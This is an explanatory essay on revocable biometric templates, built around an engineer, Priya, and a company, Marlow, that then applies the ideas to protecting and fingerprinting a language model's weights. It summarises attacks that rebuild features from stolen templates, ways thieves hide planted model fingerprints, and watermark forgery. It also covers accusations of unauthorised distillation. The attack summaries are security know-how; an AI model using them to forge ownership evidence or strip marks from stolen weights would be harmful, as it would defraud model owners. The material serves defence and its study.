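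Suppose Marlow keeps Dot's recovery key in a locked room, and an engineer called Priya opens the door with her fingerprint. When she enrols, the reader scans her finger and stores a template, a set of numbers describing her fingerprint. On each visit, the reader scans her finger again and compares the result with the template. A thief who copies the reader's database may be able to impersonate her. She could switch to another finger up to nine times, but *Feature extraction and learning approaches for cancellable biometrics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that she can't change her biometric data as she would a password.

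Illinois lawmakers wrote into the state's biometric privacy law that someone whose biometrics are compromised "has no recourse". In *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025) call this a misunderstanding, because a template depends on the software that computed it and the system's owner can replace it. But an unprotected template can reveal the trait. In *Benchmarking of Cancelable Biometrics for Deep Templates*, Otroshi Shahreza, Melzi and colleagues (2023) cite attacks that rebuilt approximate faces and fingerprints from stored templates.

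### Enrolling, matching and revoking

A cancelable system never stores Priya's features directly. It stores

T = f(x, k)

Here x is the set of features from her scan, k is a key, f is the transformation and T is the protected template. Marlow would use it like this:

1. To enrol Priya, the reader extracts x from her finger, chooses a random k and stores T. It then deletes the scan and x.
2. When she returns, the reader extracts new features x′, computes f(x′, k) and opens the door if the result is close enough to T. It never has to recover x.
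3. After a theft, Marlow deletes T, chooses a new key and scans her finger again to make a new template.

Priya has to come back for the last step because Marlow didn't keep her features. Rescanning three engineers is a small nuisance, but a bank with a million customers would have to rescan all of them.

An ordinary hash function doesn't work as f, because two scans of a finger are never identical. The finger lands at a different angle or the skin stretches, and even a tiny difference produces an unrelated hash. Most transformations therefore turn similar features into similar templates. This lets the fingerprint reader recognise Priya, but it also gives an attacker information to exploit.

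The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 sets four requirements for protected templates. Revocability means the owner can cancel a leaked template and make a new one from the same trait. Unlinkability means nobody can tell whether two templates come from the same person, so a thief with the databases of both Marlow and Priya's gym can't match her records. Non-invertibility means nobody can feasibly work out the original features from the template. Finally, the system must be about as accurate as it would be without protection. This last requirement conflicts with the others, because a transformation that produced random noise would be perfectly unlinkable and non-invertible but would make it impossible to recognise Priya.

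### A hundred templates from one finger

Dwivedi and Dey (2018), in *Generating protected fingerprint template utilizing coprime mapping transformation*, hide a fingerprint's features among random numbers. Their software finds the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. It divides the area around each one into eight sectors and finds the nearest other minutia in each sector. For each pair, it records the number of ridges between the two points and the ridges' average angle. A print with 50 minutiae gives 50 × 8 × 2 = 800 numbers, which the software scatters across an 800-by-800 grid, filling the remaining cells with random numbers.

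The key consists of a starting row, a starting column, and the number of rows and columns to jump each time. In an eight-by-eight grid, a start at row 2, column 2 with jumps of 3 and 5 leads to (5, 7), then (8, 4), then (3, 1), wrapping round at the edges. Each jump must be coprime with the grid's size (sharing no factor except 1) so that the path visits every row and column once before it returns to the start, and no feature overwrites another. To revoke a template, the owner picks four new numbers.

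To test this, Dwivedi and Dey made 100 templates from the same fingerprint, each with a different key. The scores below are for FVC2002 DB2, a public set of 800 fingerprint images from 100 people. A score is the share of minutiae in the new print that match the stored template.

| Comparison | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine pairs | 0.576 | 0.020 |
| Different people | 0.202 | 0.031 |
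| Old and new templates of the same finger | 0.209 | 0.037 |

The last two means should be close, because a revoked template should help a thief no more than a stranger's finger would. They differ by 0.007, less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The genuine mean is almost ten standard deviations above the mean for old templates, and the system accepted none of the old templates. If old templates had scored 0.4 on average, the system might have accepted some, and anyone with both databases could have guessed which records belonged to the same person.

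The test assumes that the thief submits the old template unchanged, but an informed thief would first try to recover the features. With the old key, the thief could follow the jumps through the grid and read off all 800 numbers. Dwivedi and Dey consider this extremely hard because the positions look random, but their matching software uses the key to find the features in the same way.

The paper estimates that a thief without the key would need 409 billion attempts to guess it. The real number seems to be smaller, because only 319 of the possible jumps are coprime with 800, which leaves about 65 billion keys (640,000 starting cells × 319²). A computer trying a million keys a second would finish in 18 hours, although the thief would also need a way to distinguish real ridge features from the random numbers around them.

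### When a thief has the key

Marlow could store k on a card that Priya carries, so a thief would have to steal both the card and the database. If Marlow instead stores k in the database with T, one break-in exposes both.

Secret keys can also make a biometric system look more accurate than it is. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system rejects the same share of genuine users as it accepts of strangers. In the coprime study, this rate was 0.89% on DB2 without any transformation. It fell to zero when each person had a separate secret key, but was 1.39% when everyone had the same key, which simulates a thief who knows the victim's key.

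Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues made the same comparison for six schemes. The table gives equal error rates for four of them on irises and faces.

| Scheme | Iris, key secret | Iris, key stolen | Face, key secret | Face, key stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioHashing | 0.14% | 2.77% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| MLP-Hash | 0.11% | 4.14% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Rand-Hash | 0% | 19.76% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Bloom filters | 4.69% | 29.26% | 2.19% | 35.40% |

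Without protection, the rate was 2.05% for irises and 0.02% for faces. BioHashing therefore seems to make iris recognition about fifteen times more accurate, but the whole improvement comes from the key. After a theft, it is less accurate than the unprotected system. Results for one trait are also a poor guide to results for another. With stolen keys, Rand-Hash's error rate on irises rose from zero to nearly one in five, but it still made no errors on finger veins.

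All six schemes did very well on unlinkability. The researchers used a measure from Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2018), in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems*. It takes pairs of templates made with different keys and computes, for each match score s,

D(s) = p(same person | s) − p(different people | s)

The average of D(s) over the scores of same-person pairs is close to 0 if the scores reveal nothing and close to 1 if they identify the person. The highest average in the benchmark was 0.0735, and most were about 0.01. These are good results, but like the test with 100 templates, this measure compares templates directly and doesn't cover a thief who uses the keys to rebuild the features.

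### Rebuilding features from stolen templates

Dong, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Security Risk of Cancelable Biometrics*, carried out that attack. One of their targets was BioHashing, which turns a face into a string of bits. The key generates a random vector bᵢ for each bit, and the system computes

cᵢ = 1 if x · bᵢ > τ, and 0 otherwise

where τ is a fixed threshold. Each bit shows on which side of a plane the features lie. Two photographs of Priya give features that are close together, so they fall on the same side of most planes. To revoke the template, the owner chooses new vectors, and therefore new planes.

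Suppose a thief steals Priya's face template and key from Marlow and wants to get into her bank account:

1. The thief generates 200 random sets of features and transforms each one with Marlow's key.
2. The thief keeps the sets whose templates are closest to the stolen one, mixes them, makes small random changes and tries again.
3. When the match stops improving, the thief transforms the best set with the bank's key and submits the result.

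The rebuilt features needn't resemble Priya's real ones, as long as the bank's system accepts them. With 500-bit templates, the system accepted rebuilt features in 85.5% of cases, compared with 5.2% for an ordinary stranger's features. In a separate test, the success rate rose from 80% with one stolen template per person to 96% with four.

Shorter templates resisted the attack better because they contain less information about the face. At 100 bits the attack worked only 14% of the time, but at 16 bits the system wrongly accepted 24% of ordinary strangers. Dong and colleagues advise against both very short and very long templates. They also argue that any scheme that keeps similar features similar must leak some information about those features.

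The 85.5% figure overstates how practical this attack is. The thief needs the keys of both systems, both systems must extract features with the same software, and the thief must submit features directly rather than through a camera. If the bank's key stays secret, the attack fails. It also succeeded less than 9% of the time against an improved version of Bloom filters when the second system used new keys. But Bloom filters were the least accurate scheme for irises in the later benchmark, so the owner would get more mistakes in exchange for that resistance.

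If Marlow revokes Priya's BioHash and a thief steals the replacement and its key too, the thief has a second set of planes around almost the same point. Each further theft narrows down Priya's features, so Marlow can't keep revoking templates indefinitely without also fixing the leak.

### When the trait leaks from somewhere else

Priya leaves her fingerprints on every mug she picks up. A thief who copies one well enough doesn't need the database, and changing the key k won't stop him, because the reader applies the current key to whatever fingerprint it scans. Similarly, changing the passphrase in ACE-GF doesn't stop a thief who has the root secret.

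Marlow would have to rely on other defences, such as a fingerprint reader that checks for signs of a living finger or also requires a card. Marlow could also use a trait that Priya can change. *BlowLive* (2026) recognises people by the sound of their blowing. After a leak, a user can keep the same blowing pattern and get a new random secret, or learn a new pattern. The second option makes the trait more like a password, so the user has to remember it.

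### Newer ways to replace a template

Bhatta and colleagues replace the face-recognition network instead of a key. They trained ten networks separately with the same design, data and settings. The networks' average accuracy was 97.49%, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, but their templates were incompatible. Two photographs of the same person, processed by different networks, typically had a lower similarity score than photographs of two different people processed by the same network. After a theft, the system's owner can therefore move the victim to another network, where the stolen template will typically match the victim's new one less closely than a stranger's template from that network would. Other users don't need to enrol again.

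The method worked less well with vision transformers, a newer type of network, because their accuracy varied more from one training run to the next. Bhatta and colleagues argue that an attacker needs detailed knowledge of the network to rebuild a face from a template, but someone who breaks into the server may get the network too. They also assume that photographs of people's faces are already public, so the system still needs a way to reject a photograph held up to the camera.

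*Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues, 2025) plans for a thief who gets everything on an aid worker's phone, including all its keys. Aid workers may use these phones without an internet connection to check who should receive food or medicine. After the Taliban took control of Afghanistan, they used biometric devices that the US Army had left behind to find out who had worked with the army.

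The researchers ruled out encryption because the thief would also have the decryption key, and avoided hashing schemes partly because some had proved fragile. They chose PolyProtect, which combines seven features at a time into one number:

p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + c₇v₇^e₇

The values v are the features. The coefficients c are whole numbers from −100 to 100, and the exponents e are the numbers 1 to 7 in a random order. Each person has a different set of c and e, which acts as the key. If the groups of seven features don't overlap, the 512 features of a face become 74 numbers. Even a thief who knows every c and e has only one equation for the seven unknown features in each group.

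This is a better defence than hiding the features in a grid, but it weakens with each revocation if thieves keep stealing the new templates. Each stolen template gives them another equation for the same seven features. After seven thefts they would have as many equations as unknowns, and a computer might find an approximate solution. Differences between scans would make this harder, while knowing what face features usually look like would make it easier. An aid agency should probably not count on more than a few safe replacements.

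In *From Classification to Consistent Templates*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a way to use an ordinary hash. In one test they enrolled 200 people and trained 16 classifiers, networks that each assign a face one of 200 numbered labels. The numbering differs between classifiers, so the same person might be 17 in one and 142 in another. If all 16 recognise the person, their labels form the same sequence every time. The system combines this sequence with a random string and stores only the hash. To revoke it, the system's owner changes the string, which doesn't have to be secret, and scans the person again.

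The stored hashes gave no useful measure of how close a guess was, so Dong's attack can't use them to improve its guesses. However, a mistake by any one classifier locks Priya out. The system accepted genuine users 91.92% of the time, down from 95.79% with a single classifier, but wrongly accepted about one stranger in 200,000 instead of one in 4,700.

A thief who guessed sequences at random would face 200¹⁶ possibilities, or about 7 × 10³⁶. But Song and colleagues assume that the thief has the trained classifiers, so the thief could run photographs of Priya through them instead of guessing. Their security analysis doesn't cover attacks on the classifiers. They also leave the problem of adding new people for later work, so Marlow would probably have to retrain the classifiers whenever it hired an engineer.

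### Treating model weights as a trait

The same formula can produce a replaceable proof that a system has Dot's weights. Suppose Marlow chooses a random key k and computes

T = H(k ∥ Dot's weights)

where H is an ordinary hash function. It gives k and T to the parts supplier. When the supplier wants to check that it is dealing with a system that has Dot's model, it sends k and expects T in return. Each pair works once, so Marlow supplies a list of them. If the list leaks, Marlow cancels it and makes another with new keys. The thief of the old list can't answer the new questions without the weights.

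The proof resembles a protected template, and the weights resemble the finger. In some ways, the weights are easier to protect than a finger. They are identical every time the software reads them, so Marlow doesn't need a transformation that tolerates small differences. The hash doesn't reveal how close a guess is, and nobody can reconstruct billions of weights from it.

A thief who copies the weights can answer every question on every future list, just as a thief with a perfect copy of Priya's finger could open the door under any key. But Marlow, unlike Priya, can change the trait. It can train Dot a little further and make new lists from the new weights, which the thief doesn't have. In the experiment by Bhatta and colleagues, separately trained face recognition networks had incompatible templates but were almost equally accurate, which suggests that changing the weights needn't reduce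 ability, at least for face recognition. Training a large language model again from scratch would cost far more, but even a small adjustment changes the hash. Marlow would only have to make sure that the thief couldn't guess or repeat the adjustment.

This lets the supplier recognise the real Dot again, but the thief's copy keeps all its abilities. A copied model works without any verifier, unlike a copied fingerprint, which is useful for impersonation only while some scanner accepts it. The same would be true of the networks in Bhatta and colleagues' system. Retiring a network makes the templates it produced almost worthless, but a thief with a copy of the network could still use it to recognise faces as accurately as before.

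Model weights also have no equivalent of the check for a living finger. A rubber fingerprint differs from Priya's finger in warmth, texture and pulse, which a good fingerprint reader may detect. An exact copy of Dot's weights is identical to the original, so the supplier must also check Marlow's own key.

Few people could alter an iris to avoid recognition, but a thief can adjust a stolen model's weights slightly, with little effect on what it can do, and its hash will no longer match Marlow's records. An exact hash therefore lets Marlow prove that it has the current Dot but is unreliable for finding stolen copies of the old one. To recognise an altered copy, Marlow needs a test that tolerates small changes, such as a model fingerprint, and a thief may be able to exploit that tolerance as Dong and colleagues did with faces.

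## Identifying leaked weights with replaceable fingerprints

A hash can't identify an altered copy of Dot, and if a thief runs the copy behind a website, Marlow never sees the files. Marlow can then only ask the copy questions and check its answers for a model fingerprint, a behaviour or property that lets an owner recognise a copy.

Some fingerprints are natural, such as a model's habitual choice of words. Owners plant others by training the model to give unusual answers to secret questions. Planted fingerprints require preparation, unlike natural ones, but give stronger evidence. An owner who plants many can switch to an unused question after a thief learns an old one.

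### Recognising a model by its habits

Suppose a repair website called Spinwell launches an assistant that sounds suspiciously like Dot. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, describe a test that needs only Spinwell's answers:

1. Marlow asks Spinwell a set of ordinary questions and saves the answers.
2. It runs each answer through Dot and records the probability that Dot assigns to each successive word.
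3. It does the same with several unrelated public models.
4. A small neural network, trained to tell these models apart, compares the patterns. If the answers fit Dot much better than the other models, Spinwell is probably running a descendant of Dot.

Models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The underlying probabilities vary less, which makes them a better fingerprint than the wording.

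Yang and colleagues tested the method on altered copies of six models. The copies had been trained further, compressed, merged with other models or given new system prompts. At a threshold that matched 3% of unrelated models, the test detected 54% of the copies for one Llama model, 87–93% for four other models and 100% for a Qwen model.

A 3% false-match rate is far too high to support an accusation. If Marlow tested 1,000 repair websites and one of them had stolen Dot, about 30 innocent websites would also match.

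Marlow built Dot by fine-tuning somebody else's model. Another company may have lawfully fine-tuned the same base model, and its assistant would probably share many of Dot's habits. Marlow should therefore include the base model among the models it compares with Dot.

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) limits the possible answers to each question, which makes them easier to compare, but warns that unrelated models may answer identically because they share public knowledge. For example, if Dot and Spinwell both advise checking the filter when a machine won't drain, Marlow can't conclude that they are related.

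### Planting secret questions

Marlow can get better evidence from a question to which only Dot gives a particular answer. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, describe a way to plant thousands of them. For Dot, it would work like this:

1. Marlow has a language model write a natural-sounding question, such as "What should I call my new washing machine?"
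2. It lists the possible first words of Dot's answer, from most to least likely, and sets aside the top words that together account for 80% of the probability. These might include "Bubbles" and "Splash".
3. It picks one of the next three words at random, say "Admiral". The answer is sensible but uncommon.
4. It repeats this for every question, then trains Dot to give the chosen answers.

Earlier methods paired natural questions with random answers, such as "gravel". These answers are distinctive, but training a model to give many of them damages its other answers. Other methods used random strings as questions. Models can learn thousands of these without much harm, but a thief can easily recognise such questions and refuse to answer them.

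Training on the planted pairs can also make a model forget other things. To limit this, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues mix in ordinary text generated by the original model and, after each training step, average the new weights with the original ones.

### Deciding whether the answers match

Suppose Marlow asks Spinwell ten of the secret questions, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each planted answer by luck. Marlow decides in advance that three or more planted answers count as a match. If the questions are independent, the chance of falsely matching an innocent service is

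P(at least 3) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ − 45 × 0.01² × 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.00011

or about one in 8,800. This is strong evidence against a single suspect but weaker in a wide search. If Marlow tested 1,000 innocent services, it would have about an 11% chance of at least one false match. Raising the threshold to four would reduce the false-match rate to about one in 500,000 per service.

A stricter threshold also misses more stolen copies, because further training can erase some of the planted answers. If half survive in Spinwell's copy, ten questions will produce at least three matches 94.5% of the time, but at least four only 83%.

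The calculation depends heavily on the 1% figure. In the experiments by Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, the original model gave the planted answers with an average probability of 1.4% before training, so 1% is plausible. But they choose each answer from three candidates, so their mathematical guarantee is only that another model's chance of matching is at most one in three. At that rate, an innocent service would get three or more of ten right about 70% of the time.

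Marlow can compensate for a high chance of luck by asking more questions. The guarantee for *M* questions, when the owner claims a match above *m* planted answers and chooses each answer from *k* candidates, is

false-match rate ≤ exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

With 100 questions, a threshold of 60 and three candidates, this is below one in a million. Marlow could also measure the rate of lucky answers by putting its questions to models that can't be copies of Dot. These should include other repair assistants, which are more likely than a general chatbot to share Dot's answers.

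### How many questions a model can hold

In *OML*, a proposal for distributing models while keeping some control over their use, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) planted up to about 1,000 fingerprint pairs in a model with roughly seven billion weights. The model's accuracy stayed close to the original's. When they planted up to 2,000 pairs and then trained the model further on ordinary data, about half or more of the pairs survived, and the model scored within a few points of its original accuracy.

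Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs in a Llama model with eight billion weights without significantly lowering its score on a standard set of tests. They also compared ways of planting 1,024 pairs. In this table, the safeguards are adding ordinary text and averaging weights, and a higher test score is better.

| Planted answers | Safeguards used? | Test score | Pairs surviving further training |
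|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Sensible but uncommon | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Sensible but uncommon | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

For the uncommon answers, the safeguards raised the test score by 3.1 points but reduced survival by about 20 percentage points. An owner who expects thieves to retrain the model might skip the safeguards and accept the lower score. The share of pairs that survives also falls as the owner plants more, though it was still above 60% with 8,192 pairs.

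The method worked on models with one, three and eight billion weights, which are small by the standards of late 2026. Those results don't establish how many pairs a leading developer's model could hold.

### A budget of questions

Marlow has to show Spinwell each secret question to use it. If Marlow then accuses Spinwell and presents the answers as proof, Spinwell can filter out those questions or train the model to answer them differently. It can also warn other thieves. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) therefore allows each question-answer pair to be used only once.

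A quiet check may not reveal which question is the test, because Spinwell's other users also ask about washing machines. But Spinwell could be saving every question, and Marlow can't know whether Spinwell has worked out which ones were tests. The cautious assumption is that a pair can't be reused once Marlow has tested any suspect with it.

Suppose Marlow plants 1,000 pairs and runs ten checks a week, using five pairs in each. It uses up 50 pairs a week, so the supply lasts 20 weeks. At that rate, a year of checks would take 2,600 pairs, and 24,576 pairs would last more than nine years.

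Five questions are enough for a first check. If Marlow follows up on any service that gives at least two planted answers, about one innocent service in 1,000 will need a second check. If half the pairs have survived in a stolen copy, the first check will catch it 81% of the time. Marlow can then test each suspected service with another ten pairs.

Marlow can save more pairs by starting with the natural fingerprint, which relies on ordinary questions it can reuse. In a search of 1,000 websites, the method from Yang and colleagues would leave about 31 suspects. Asking each suspect ten secret questions would use 310 pairs, whereas asking every website would use 10,000. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, the chance of falsely matching any of the 30 innocent suspects would be about 0.3%. But the first test may miss the thief, as it missed 46% of the copies of one Llama model.

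### A different set for each customer

As with marker phrases in prompts, Marlow could plant a different set of pairs in each repair shop's copy and tell from Spinwell's answers whose copy had leaked.

In 2024 an anonymous user posted the model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was a company's proprietary model, shared privately with early users. If each early user's copy had carried its own set of fingerprint pairs, the company could have found out whose copy had leaked.

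Customers can try to defeat the fingerprints by working together. Three customers, for example, could run their copies of the model side by side and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. If each secret question and answer pair is in only one customer's copy, every secret question produces a disagreement, and the customers avoid answering any of them.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues solve this by planting each pair in a random subset of the copies. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, they planted each pair in about 24% of the copies. With more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 per copy, they could almost always identify at least one of the colluding customers.

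This works because some pairs end up in all three copies. With 2,048 pairs, about 29 would (0.243³ × 2,048). The dishonest shops' copies all give the same answers to these, so the shops don't notice the questions. An innocent shop's copy would contain only about seven of the 29, so the three dishonest shops stand out. The number of pairs needed rises steeply with the number of colluders, but so does their computing bill, because they have to run every copy for every question.

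### Planting marks before a theft

These pairs must be in the weights before anyone steals them. Suppose a thief copies Dot in March, and in April Marlow sends the repair shops a new version trained with 1,000 fresh pairs. The new pairs will help identify that version if it leaks, but they won't help identify the March copy, which doesn't contain them. If Marlow had planted no marks by March, it would have to rely on Dot's natural fingerprint to identify the stolen copy.

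Replacing a fingerprint is less useful than replacing a key or a protected biometric template, because Marlow can't add a mark to weights on someone else's computer. It can only use the spare marks it planted earlier.

Marlow should plant the first set before it copies Dot to any shared storage, since a thief may take the model before its release. It also has to store the list of questions and answers separately from the weights, because a thief who gets both can remove the marks with targeted training. Oh and colleagues describe this removal as easy for someone who knows the pairs.

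### Thieves who hide the marks

Most fingerprint tests involve changes that an honest user might also make, such as further training on ordinary text, but a thief can do more. In September 2025, Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested ten schemes against a host who has the stolen weights, knows how the fingerprinting method works and controls every answer that users see. The host doesn't know the secret questions and has no other model of equal quality.

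For eight of the ten schemes, every secret question failed to produce a match. For the other two, 94% and 65% of the questions failed, although the paper's abstract describes all ten as completely bypassed. In most cases, the host could prevent matches without making the model much less useful to ordinary users. One of the defeated schemes was the method for planting uncommon answers, which Nasery had also helped develop.

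The schemes had four kinds of weakness. Some required an exact answer, so a small change could avoid a match. Some trained the model to be unusually confident about its planted answers. Some used questions unlike anything a person would ask, and some left a statistical pattern that also appeared in ordinary answers.

The failure rates are for individual questions, so an owner could sometimes identify a copy by asking more questions. If 94% of Marlow's questions failed, 100 questions would produce six planted answers on average, compared with one by luck. But that would use a tenth of Marlow's questions on one suspect. Extra questions wouldn't help with the eight schemes that had a 100% failure rate.

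Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, published a scheme in November 2025 that keeps part of the fingerprint outside the model:

1. A registration authority chooses a secret key and uses it to create an encoder, a small neural network that scrambles sentences. It gives Marlow the encoder and some sentences.
2. Marlow trains Dot to recover the original sentences from the scrambled ones. Dot's answers include extra information that allows a verifier to correct errors, much as a scratched CD can still play.
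3. In a dispute, a judge scrambles one of the registered sentences and sends it to Spinwell.
4. The judge corrects any errors in the answer and compares it with the original. If the two are similar enough, the judge concludes that Spinwell is running a copy of Dot.

A thief who steals Dot doesn't get the encoder. The judge uses a different sentence in each dispute, and Xiong and colleagues argue that seeing a few examples doesn't help a thief predict or remove the rest. Small changes to the answer don't prevent a match. The scheme identified the model in every test on 12 models, against more than ten kinds of attack. Some of those attacks reduced the success rate of earlier schemes to zero.

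These results answer the objection that owners rely too much on exact answers. But Xiong and colleagues chose the attacks themselves, and the September study came too early to include iSeal. A scrambled sentence also probably looks unlike a customer's question, so Spinwell could recognise and refuse it. The scheme also needs a registration authority and a judge whom both sides trust.

Two schemes from September 2026 avoid strange questions by spreading the mark over many ordinary answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organise its conclusions in secret patterns when answering questions on certain subjects. For example, Dot might end its advice on leaks with a cause, an exception and a next step, in that order. One such answer is weak evidence, but the owner can combine many. The method identified the marked model in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, with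 no false matches among the unmarked models tested.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) encodes the owner's signature in the meaning of a model's answers to natural questions, so the owner can recover it even if some answers change. The paper reports that the signature survives further training, compression, merging with other models, the removal of some weights and changes to the questions.

Spreading the mark is a sensible response to the September 2025 attacks, because a thief can't remove it by blocking a few questions. But the earlier schemes had also survived ordinary changes before someone designed attacks against them. Marlow shouldn't depend on either new scheme until independent researchers have tried to defeat it with attacks designed for it.

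### Evidence for a host or a court

A fingerprint has already helped get a model withdrawn. In 2024, the developers of Llama3-V released it without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model they had derived it from. Nasery, Contente and colleagues report that members of the public compared the two models' behaviour, and the resulting criticism led to Llama3-V's withdrawal. MiniCPM's weights were public, so the dispute was about credit rather than theft.

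A hosting company or a court would need better evidence if Spinwell denied the claim. Marlow would first have to show that it chose the questions and answers before the dispute. Otherwise, Marlow could query Spinwell's model, pick out unusual answers and claim to have planted them. Xiong and colleagues raise this objection to natural fingerprints in general, since anyone with access to a model can look for distinctive behaviour and claim the model as their own.

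Marlow can prepare by hashing each pair together with a random number and having an independent service record the hashes and the date. In a dispute, Marlow reveals ten pairs and their random numbers. The court can check them against the recorded hashes while the other 990 stay secret. Marlow can't use those ten pairs again, because it has to show them to Spinwell as well.

An independent expert should ask the questions, so that nobody has to rely on Marlow's account of the answers. The expert should set the threshold in advance and put the same questions to several unrelated models. Ten planted answers from Spinwell and none from the others would be persuasive. Three from Spinwell and two from another company's model would suggest that Marlow had underestimated the chance that a model would give a planted answer by chance.

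Even a perfect match doesn't prove that Spinwell has the weights. Its website could be passing each question to Marlow's own service and copying the reply. Marlow should search its logs for the secret questions. If they arrived just as the expert was asking Spinwell, revoking one customer's access will solve the problem. Spinwell might also have a lawful copy through a repair shop whose contract allows it to share Dot.

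*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns that services running AI models for customers may spoof the fingerprint of a different model, which could let them charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one. This gives Marlow another reason to use questions that nobody outside the company has seen.

The best evidence would be the weights themselves. If a court ordered Spinwell to hand them over, an expert could compare them directly with Dot's, and a matching hash or model signature would be enough to identify an unaltered copy. But Xiong and colleagues warn that if anyone could demand a rival's weights by claiming ownership, people could use false claims to steal models. A court could reduce this risk by first requiring a match on secret questions, then giving both sets of weights to a neutral expert.

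### What the owner can do after a match

If Spinwell stores its copy of Dot with a hosting company, Marlow can send the evidence to that company and ask it to take the model down. Removing the model stops new downloads there, but people who already have the files keep them, and the thief can upload them elsewhere. If Spinwell only rents computers, Marlow can ask the rental company to end the service, but a thief who owns suitable hardware doesn't need either company.

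Legal action may lead to compensation or an order to stop using the model, but Marlow has to identify the thief and find a court that has power over them. Marlow is in a stronger position against a repair shop that has signed a contract. Cheng and colleagues propose a scheme in which a company that runs someone else's model pays a deposit and reports every use. Independent testers then ask the model secret questions, and if it gives a planted answer and the company hasn't reported that use, the company loses its deposit.

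This can deter fairly small amounts of cheating. If a company hides a fraction α of its use and testers ask *n* secret questions, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

Asking 50 questions gives a 99.5% chance of catching a shop that hides a tenth of its use. If half the fingerprint pairs no longer work, the chance falls to 92%. But Spinwell stole Dot, so it has no deposit to lose.

Cheng and colleagues also consider models that would need the owner's permission for every answer. Anyone with the weights can delete a simple permission check. Encryption could enforce the rule by making the answers unreadable without the owner's key, but it often makes computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. It also wouldn't help if a thief stole the unencrypted weights from Marlow.

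Marlow can also train a new model with new marks and secure its weights better. If the new Dot is much better than the stolen one, customers have less reason to use Spinwell. Marlow should find the source of the leak first. A match on one shop's pairs narrows that search, even if Marlow never recovers the copy.

### Keys for watermarks in text

A fingerprint identifies a model, while an output watermark identifies text that a model wrote. Marlow might use a watermark to check whether a letter promising a free washing machine really came from Dot. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains a common method. Before Dot writes each word, the software combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to mark a quarter of the vocabulary as "green". It then makes Dot slightly more likely to choose a green word.

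To check a text, Marlow counts its green words with the same key. A 200-word letter by someone else should have about 50. If a letter of that length has 90, that is 6.5 standard deviations above the expected count, so Marlow can be confident that the letter carries the watermark.

Anyone who learns the key can write text that passes this check, even without Dot's weights, and they may be able to get the key without breaking into Marlow. *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models* (Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues, 2025) estimated the key of a different type of watermark from a small number of samples. To pass that watermark's check, the forged text needed to be about as long as text made with the real key. The experiment used a very small model from 2022 and a simplified two-symbol vocabulary, so it doesn't show that a current commercial watermark is equally easy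 to forge.

If its key leaks, Marlow can switch to a new one immediately. Forgeries made with the old key will then fail the check for new text. But Dot's earlier letters still carry the old watermark, so Marlow has to keep the old key to recognise them. It should record when it used each key and when it believes the key leaked.

A thief with the watermark key can backdate a forged letter, as with a stolen signing key. Marlow should therefore trust an old watermark only if an independent record, such as a customer's email archive, shows that the text existed before the leak. If people can work out the key from Dot's published answers, Marlow may not know when someone has done so, so it should replace the key regularly without waiting for a theft.

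Keeping many keys increases the risk of false matches. Suppose Marlow replaces the key every month and each check has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly matching an unmarked text. To check a letter from an unknown month last year, Marlow has to try 12 keys, which raises the chance of a false match to about 12 in 10,000. To keep it at one in 10,000, Marlow would need a stricter threshold for each key, with a false match rate of about one in 120,000.

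A new watermark key doesn't help identify stolen weights if separate software adds the watermark, because the thief can run Dot without that software. Gu and colleagues found that a model can learn to produce the watermark itself, but further training on ordinary text can remove this ability. Changing the key would also require retraining the model, and the thief's copy would keep the old watermark.

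### Copying a model through its answers

As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer seems to have publicly confirmed that intruders stole the complete weights of one of its models, though a theft could have gone unnoticed or undisclosed. The weights exposed in the Fireworks breach were incomplete.

Attempts to copy a model through its answers are much better documented. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs so that it learns some of the same abilities. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, treats this as a common and useful technique when the original model's developer has authorised it. The dispute is about companies that do it without permission.

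On 8 September 2026, NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies traced the campaigns to at least late 2024 and believed that the Chinese government probably knew of them. The next day, China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

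Anthropic had already accused three of the companies in February. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. More than 13 million of the exchanges came from MiniMax's campaign, which focused on coding and tool use, according to Just Security.

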